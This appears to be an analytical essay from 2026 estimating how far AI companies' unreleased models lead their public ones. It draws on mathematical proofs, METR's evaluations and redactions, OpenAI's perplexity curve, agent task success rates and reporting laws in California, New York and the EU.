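People can also help without intending to. OpenAI started work on Navier–Stokes on 1 September after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous maths problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been doing related research with Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI had learned of a promising direction from their work. OpenAI said it had not looked at their data, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of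 its products had helped to improve its models. Sam Altman said the two approaches appeared different. Even if OpenAI took nothing from the mathematicians, the rumours gave it reason to think the problem was worth spending millions on.

Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) that an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it improved a lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy it. Alpöge announced his proof 102 days later. Claude may have become much better at mathematics in that time, or Alpöge may have contributed more than the staff who ran the August attempt. Alpöge also had OpenAI's October result to build on. The two dates alone do not show how much each of these mattered.

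### Public models on the same problems

The best way to test whether an internal model is ahead is to give a public one the same problems and the same resources. The olympiad of July 2025 shows why this is necessary. OpenAI's experimental model earned a gold medal, but this was poor evidence that it had a new level of ability. In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI found that the five problems the unreleased models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved.

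DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialist model from DeepSeek that anyone could download, had reached a gold-medal score on the same olympiad by 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement. It needed more inference compute than usual. Its training data could have included solutions to the 2025 problems, but it also scored nearly perfectly on an older university contest. The public therefore probably had something comparable to Alexander Wei's model at OpenAI within about four months. DeepSeek may even have matched that model before OpenAI sold anything as good.

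First Proof, a February 2026 challenge, was a cleaner test because no model could have found the answers on the internet. Eleven mathematicians gave AI a week to solve ten unpublished problems from their own research. Pachocki said an internal OpenAI model had probably solved at least five, one fewer than he first claimed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

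The model was still in training at the time. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the model solved two of the problems at first and at least three more as training continued. A comparison with a public model would therefore have shown a very different lead at the beginning of the week than at the end.

Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that, as of August, people outside OpenAI still didn't know how much better Astra was at mathematics than the public models Fable and Sol.

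There is some indirect evidence about the October problems. Mathematicians had been able to use GPT-6 Astra for about a month, and if a few hundred dollars of use could settle famous problems, someone would probably have settled a few. But few people would try thousands of problems to solve 9% of them, so the public models may have had abilities that nobody had paid to discover.

#### How to run a fair comparison

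Running a public model on the 372 October problems would understate its ability relative to the internal model. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 of the 4,000 problems are within the internal model's reach and that it succeeds on each of these 46.5% of the time. It will then make progress on about 372. Given only those 372 problems, a public model of exactly equal ability would make progress on about 173 and look less than half as good, even though the internal model would also make progress on only about 173 if it were run on them again.

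A fairer test would draw 100 problems at random from all 4,000. By Leech and colleagues' estimate, this would cost $10,000 to $100,000, which a university could afford. A public model as good as OpenAI's should make progress on about nine of the 100, and the chance of it making progress on none would be less than one in 10,000.

The public model's release date matters too. GPT-6 Astra came out before October, so it can't have been trained on the published proofs, though testers would have to cut off its internet access to keep it from looking them up. GPT-6.2 Astra came out afterwards and might have been trained on them. Even a model that wasn't trained on the proofs gets help from a prompt that tells it whether the conjecture is true. Looking for a fast 3-SAT algorithm is much easier when you know that one exists, which may be partly why simpler refutations appeared within days.

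### A lower bound on the lead

With a date for a result, one can put a minimum on the time lead without knowing anything else about the internal model. Let *I* be the date when a capability first existed inside the company, and *P* the date when the public first had a model of equal capability. The time lead is *P* − *I*. If an unreleased model produced a result on date *t*, then *I* is no later than *t*. If no public model can match the result by date *s*, then *P* is later than *s*. It follows that

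*P* − *I* ≥ *s* − *t*.

OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts on 6 October. If no public model could match that work by 6 December, OpenAI's time lead in mathematics was at least 61 days.

The "if" matters because OpenAI released a new flagship model in the meantime. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra* that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came out on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra is a substantial improvement in a related field. It scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

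The headings of OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cover professional documents, computer use, coding, cybersecurity and safety, but not mathematics. OpenAI would presumably have given mathematics more prominence if it had just released the model that wrote the 722 papers, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably a different model. It could still be as good at mathematics. If it is, and no earlier public model was, the minimum lead falls to 42 days.

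The bound doesn't hold if GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, could have produced the October results for the same money. OpenAI's statements suggest that it could not. When OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September, it described the internal model that produced it as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The October model was presumably that one or a later one. OpenAI had a reason to boast about its internal model, but the comparison also risked making a product it had launched five days earlier look weak.

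One can also set *t* earlier by trusting the company's own dates. For example, OpenAI's paper proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*, has the date 23 September in its file name. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is intractable to get even a slightly better approximation than today's standard method gives. The table applies the same calculation to five results.

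| Result | Date | Minimum lead if GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public match | Minimum lead if no public model had matched it by 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, publication | 8 September | 70 days | 89 days |
| Unique Games Conjecture, OpenAI's date | 23 September | 55 days | 74 days |
| 722 manuscripts, publication | 6 October | 42 days | 61 days |
| 3-SAT algorithm, Anthropic's date | 16 October | 32 days | 51 days |
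| Riemann hypothesis, announcement | 20 November | None | 16 days |

The figures get smaller down the table only because the results get more recent. The Riemann hypothesis is surely the hardest of the five for a public model to match, and its bound will grow by a day each day until one does. The Navier–Stokes figure is the largest but also the least certain, because a member of the public with 10,000 agents and millions of dollars might have reached the same result with a weaker model.

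OpenAI published Astra's ten results on 1 August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 3 September it began giving GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and said in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying customers would get it over the following days. So the public waited a little over 33 days after the results were published, and somewhat longer after the model first had the ability. This assumes that the released version was as good at mathematics as the internal one. The released version of o3 did not match the internal one on every test.

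But by 1 September, before GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers, OpenAI was already using the stronger model on Navier–Stokes. Someone who said in August that OpenAI was about a month ahead would have been right about how far off Astra's release was, but would have understated how far OpenAI's internal models led its public ones.

None of these minimums is very long. A two-month lead makes a model about 1.4 times as capable if ability doubles every four months, and twice as capable if it doubles every two. That counts as "far more powerful" only on a generous reading, although the true lead could be much larger than the minimum.

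### Does a lead in mathematics carry over?

OpenAI says that several of its results came from general-purpose models. In May 2026, an internal system that OpenAI described as a new general-purpose reasoning model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Wei and Noam Brown had described the olympiad model in much the same way in 2025. Better general reasoning methods should also help with problems outside geometry.

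In Astra's case, early results in mathematics were a good sign of strength in other fields. The model was already known to be strong at mathematics when it came out, and it also set new records in software engineering, cybersecurity and computer use.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, suggested another reason to expect progress in mathematics to carry over to other work. In a July 2025 comment that Willison quotes, he listed obstacles that kept AI from doing good mathematical research on its own, such as trouble with long-term planning and consistency and a shortage of training data. He thought many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing other jobs. Models have now done such research, so they have presumably overcome some of these obstacles, which should make them better at other jobs too.

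Mathematics also has direct uses in security, so a lead in mathematics can become a lead in hacking without the model improving at anything else. Anthropic reported that Claude, which had earlier found mistakes in how programmers implemented encryption, had now found mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves. Such a flaw can affect every program that uses the algorithm, not just one implementation. According to Willison, Anthropic used Mythos Preview for that work and spent $100,000 on tokens.

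But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, so a company can reward a model for millions of correct proofs without paying anyone to mark them, which it can't do for legal arguments or business plans. In an email that Marcus published in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, the writer Cal Newport noted that OpenAI had tuned the model behind the Erdős result to reason at great length. That should help most when a problem has a definite answer and the model can check its progress.

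DeepSeekMath-V2 excels at mathematics without being a leader in general. OpenAI's models were also uneven within mathematics. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which had defeated experts for over twenty years, but explained its proof worse than a competent graduate student would have. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has spent much of her career on the conjecture, found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. It mentioned previous work without explaining why it applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant. She used the public Astra to piece the argument together.

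Astra's gains were uneven too. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a useful improvement, but a much smaller one than settling ten mathematical problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade.

The evidence suggests that a lead in mathematics carries over well to fields where a computer can quickly check the work, such as programming, cryptography and parts of AI research, and less well to ordinary office work. Newsroom America reports that many OpenAI employees use GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheap public model, as their default. Some may have no access to anything better, or may be saving scarce computing power for research. But if the unreleased models were far better at everyday tasks, fewer employees would probably default to the public one.

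## What have outside testers, disclosures and analysts established?

Proofs show what unreleased models can do on problems the companies chose. Outside testers can choose their own tests, and companies that publish figures regularly may have to include disappointing ones. Outside tests and regular disclosures both became more common in 2026. They confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models ahead of their public ones, and suggest some limits on what those models could do. But most of the figures measure the speed of progress or the success of AI agents at work, so readers have to infer the lead from them.

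### METR's tests at four companies

Outside testers usually see one model shortly before a company sells it, which tells them little about whether the company has something better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader assessment. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast they were improving.

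METR reported in its *Progress Report*, a later summary for its supporters, that AI agents were doing significant engineering work inside the companies. When the agents could easily check their progress, for example when rewriting an existing program, they finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement. METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges as well as what the companies told it, so these findings don't depend only on insiders' claims.

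METR also tested public models, so it had the data to compare them with internal ones, but its executive summary gives no figure for the difference. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and describes the internal agents as a group, so a reader of the summary can't tell whether Meta's best internal model was ahead of Anthropic's public one or behind it. Hardly any other outside evidence exists about internal models at Google and Meta.

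The assessment began eight days before Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, so the company's "most capable internal model" may have changed during the month. METR published on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment ended. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 Pro, so the public had partly caught up with the models METR was describing.

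#### What the companies could keep out of print

METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

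Any company could still remove or anonymise information about itself, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that some interesting details were removed without a note. These might well have included details that revealed the size of a company's lead, since such details could matter a great deal to a rival without changing METR's view of the risk.

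A company could also withdraw unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its information. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew. METR says that it offered this option partly to protect its working relationships, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

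In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. METR was already working there, and its terms give some idea of what such evaluators may be able to publish.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

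Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material, and it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. METR used this right to tell readers that most of its best evidence was missing. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic had shown METR forecasts of a future model's scores. Those forecasts might have shown outsiders how much better Anthropic expected its next model to be.

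Under terms like these, an evaluator can tell the public that the internal models are better but not by how much, so readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's contribution. It also warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

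#### What the internal scores add

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, based partly on data from unreleased models. METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, on which scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, a reading the internal models rule out.

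This is the closest thing to an outside comparison of Anthropic's internal and public models. The change in the estimate is modest, which suggests that the newest internal models stayed close to the recent trend. However, the scores are Anthropic's own, and Bot Mutiny reports that its benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with the best models already near the maximum score, so a large improvement could look small. The estimate also depends on how the data are analyzed. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 with different choices, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

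If the index rises 1.9 times as fast as it did before October 2025, a three-month lead equals 5.7 months of progress at the old pace. At 1.4 times, it equals 4.2 months.

METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Most of Anthropic's staff had been using Model 4 for about a month when METR finished its work, so the judgement presumably covers that model. This counts against the most extreme readings of "far more powerful", at least for AI research at Anthropic in October, though Mills's sources may have been describing something newer.

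#### Two versions of one risk report

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. In the private version, as described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speed-up of more than twofold seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

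Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it gave readers a less alarming picture than the private version would have. The same August report described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement". That description might have the same fault, though nobody outside the company has shown this.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also came late. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date, which is slightly longer than the time between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the sale of Fable 5. Outside checks that take this long can confirm that there was a lead, but not how large it is now.

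### OpenAI's perplexity curve

On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed that companies compare their models by how well they predict text. The paper included OpenAI's own measurements going back to GPT-3.5.

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its average loss is

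*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*.

With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e*^*L*, so *L* is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower numbers are better. Pachocki thinks the measure tracks something basic, because he sees most other training methods as ways to harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict.

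overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column here converts them into the (geometric) average probability that a model gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
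| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | About 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) describe how OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Their chart shows one unreleased internal model as a hollow square, but they left it out when they fitted a trend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and this next internal model.

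OpenAI released GPT-6.2 only five days before the essay. So even just after a release, when the gap between internal and public models should be smallest, OpenAI had a model that predicted text measurably better than anything it sold. The company had some reason to keep this private, since Pachocki writes that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. He published them anyway because he wants the industry to agree on shared safety limits. The figures might also impress investors, but others can compare them with OpenAI's next release.

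#### From perplexity to months

Cotra and colleagues found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. How much time a gap between models represents therefore depends heavily on which pace one uses. For example, if an internal model scored 0.04 lower than the best public one, the gap would equal about three months of progress at the new pace but nearly two years at the old one.

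At the new pace, a model at 0.76 is about five to six months short of the range where Pachocki expects more transformative abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, objected that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Even an exact gap in perplexity would not show what the internal model can do that the public one can't.

The chart also plots the models by release date, although OpenAI had each of them earlier. GPT-4, for example, appears at March 2023, when OpenAI had already had it for seven months. The curve therefore shows how fast OpenAI's releases improved. Calculating a time lead from it would require the date each model finished training.

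#### What the measure leaves out

Perplexity in this sense measures only pre-training. OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because most of the progress between them came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A similar chart published in June 2024 would have shown almost no lead, which would have supported Mira Murati's remark. But like her remark, it would not have reflected OpenAI's work on o1, which was already under way.

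Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress the curve leaves out. He estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all open-weight reasoning models, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true at OpenAI, about half of the improvement from one model to the next might not appear as lower perplexity. Ivanov is unsure that his result applies to closed models.

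There are also technical doubts about the test. Mowshowitz notes in Don't Worry About the Vase that models which divide text into tokens differently get different scores, and that OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the text comes from OpenAI's private code.

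No other frontier lab seems to have published a similar curve. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. Scores might not be comparable across labs, but each lab's curve would still show how far its internal models were ahead of its public ones.

### Research tasks that agents finish alone

Four days before Pachocki's essay, OpenAI reported on how well AI agents did at the research tasks its staff gave them. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

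The improvement is large but is weak evidence of a lead. OpenAI's public models also improved a lot between March and October, and the company's researchers use both public and internal models. To measure the lead, OpenAI would have to give the same tasks to its best internal model and its best public one. The tasks may also have changed. OpenAI reported in September that staff were giving agents increasingly complex work, which would make the rise in success understate the agents' improvement. But researchers also learn which tasks agents are good at, and choosing those tasks would inflate the rise.

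The failures are more informative, because if OpenAI's researchers were using its strongest internal models, those models still failed more than half the time at tasks a person can finish in a morning or an afternoon. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models. A model that solves famous mathematical problems can apparently still be unreliable at much of the work of the company that built it. Some researchers may have been using weaker models to save computing power, though, so the best model may be more capable than these figures suggest.

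Part of the companies' advantage is probably the amount of computing they can afford. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whose post Mowshowitz quotes, guessed that AI companies use "like 10,000x more compute" with their AI than the public does. He gave no source, but even if the true figure is only 100x, employees could get much more out of the same model than customers do.

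### What the law requires

Companies choose whether to publish a perplexity curve or invite METR to test their models. Laws in California and New York require them to report on internal models to the state, but not to the public. The European Union's AI Act may also apply.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also addresses internal use explicitly. Kwon and Casper compared these laws with the EU's as they stood in January 2026.

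| Law | Does it cover internal models? | What companies report | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | State officials, in confidence |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 72 hours | State officials, in confidence |
| AI Act and its Code of Practice (EU) | Unsettled | A detailed report when a model goes on the market; mainly a general safety framework for internal systems | EU regulators |

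The two state laws have similar weaknesses. Officials get summaries of test results but not the results themselves, and neither law provides for an independent check of the summaries. Neither law defines words such as "extensively", which help determine when the duties apply. New York will require developers to register, so the state will know which companies to expect reports from, but not which internal systems they have.

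It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo argues that it could, because the Act covers anyone who puts an AI system into service "for own use in the Union". An American lab that let staff in its Paris office use an unreleased model might therefore be covered. The main exception is for systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A lab might claim this exception for a model that only helps build other models, but that would be harder if its lawyers and accountants also used the model. Pistillo also thinks the Act probably doesn't cover research and testing before a model's first internal use, so regulators might not learn about an early checkpoint.

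The Code of Practice, a set of commitments for companies that make general-purpose models, bears more directly on whether internal models lead public ones. In the report on a model going on the market, companies that sign the Code must describe how they have used the model to develop other models and give a high-level account of how they plan to improve it over the next six months, including with other AI systems. A regulator might learn from the report that a stronger system exists, but probably not how strong it is.

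Quarterly reports are also slow compared with the leads they might reveal. If Anthropic had reported to California at the end of each calendar quarter, the state would have learned of Mythos Preview on 31 March 2026, five weeks after Anthropic's staff got it on 24 February and only a week before the public learned of it. A model that staff began using early in a quarter could be on public sale before the next summary was due.

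### Outside estimates of the lag

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong estimated that public models lag internal ones by three to six months, while Florian Brand suggested a few weeks to three months. The fifteen weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the sale of Fable 5 fall within the LessWrong range, but Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its hacking skills. The lag for an ordinary update could easily be shorter.

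An outside estimate can confirm what insiders say only if it rests on evidence other than their word. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya's *The Hidden AI Frontier* described the olympiad model as months from release, but this repeated OpenAI's own plan, so it does not independently support Alexander Wei's statement. Buck Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months has a similar problem because it draws on conversations with company staff and on the beliefs of those he asked.

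In an interview study by Field, Douglas and Krueger, half of 20 researchers expected labs to keep research-capable models internal. These are opinions about the future, so they would be weak evidence of a present lead even if all 20 had agreed. They are more useful as a guide to companies' incentives, which are also the basis of the most detailed argument that the lead will grow.

### Will the gap widen?

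Patel expects the leading companies to stop selling anything close to the models they use for their own research. He notes that when progress is faster, the same delay before release produces a larger gap in ability. He also argues that the delay will grow, because companies will lose more and gain less by releasing a model.

The main drawback of releasing a model is the work of preparing it for customers. A four-week research delay from this work would set a lab back twice as far if AI doubled the speed of research. Releases may also cause more political trouble. Patel thinks AI is a year or two away from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish, and that companies might then expect every release to anger workers and governments. They could avoid some of that anger by improving their models privately.

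He thinks the benefit falls because a company would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling slightly more of what it has today. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's investor letter for this, so he relies partly on a former insider's forecast. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on inside information, so readers can judge it for themselves.

His weakest premise may be that preparing a release will stay slow while research speeds up. AI agents that can run experiments can also write safeguards, build interfaces and draft legal documents. If they speed up both kinds of work equally, releases need not hold back research any more than they do now. But according to OpenAI's figures, agents are much better at some tasks than others, and better software can't easily shorten the time it takes to deal with regulators and cloud partners.

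#### The argument from competition

The main counter-argument is that a company which withholds its best model will lose customers to one that doesn't, and will then have less money to buy chips for training its next model. The record supports this, since OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than a month after Google's Gemini 3, and no model since GPT-4 has led Epoch's index for much more than three months. Anthropic also has public shareholders now, who may not want to wait years for superintelligence while rivals take its customers.

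But competition only requires a company to sell a model about as good as its rivals' public models, not the best model it has. Suppose the best rival model on sale scores 160 on Epoch's index and a lab has an internal model that scores 170. The lab can sell a model that scores 161, keep its customers and keep the better model, which is nine points ahead, to itself. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that is a lead of nearly eight months. If the lab's internal model scored only 161, it would have to sell that model or fall behind.

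Competition should therefore keep the lead small while several companies are close together, but do much less to limit a company that has pulled ahead of the others. Patel's prediction is about such a company. Companies would also find it easier to hold back their best models if they all did so, whether by agreement or because each had decided that its best models were unsafe to sell.

Whether a company keeps a new model to itself depends largely on whether the model is more valuable as a product or for research, and a law could change that. In his November essay, Dario Amodei suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a newly trained model to develop a better one. The company would then have less reason to hold the model back, because it could sell the model while it waited. Patel's stricter version would start the waiting period only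 when the model is on public sale.
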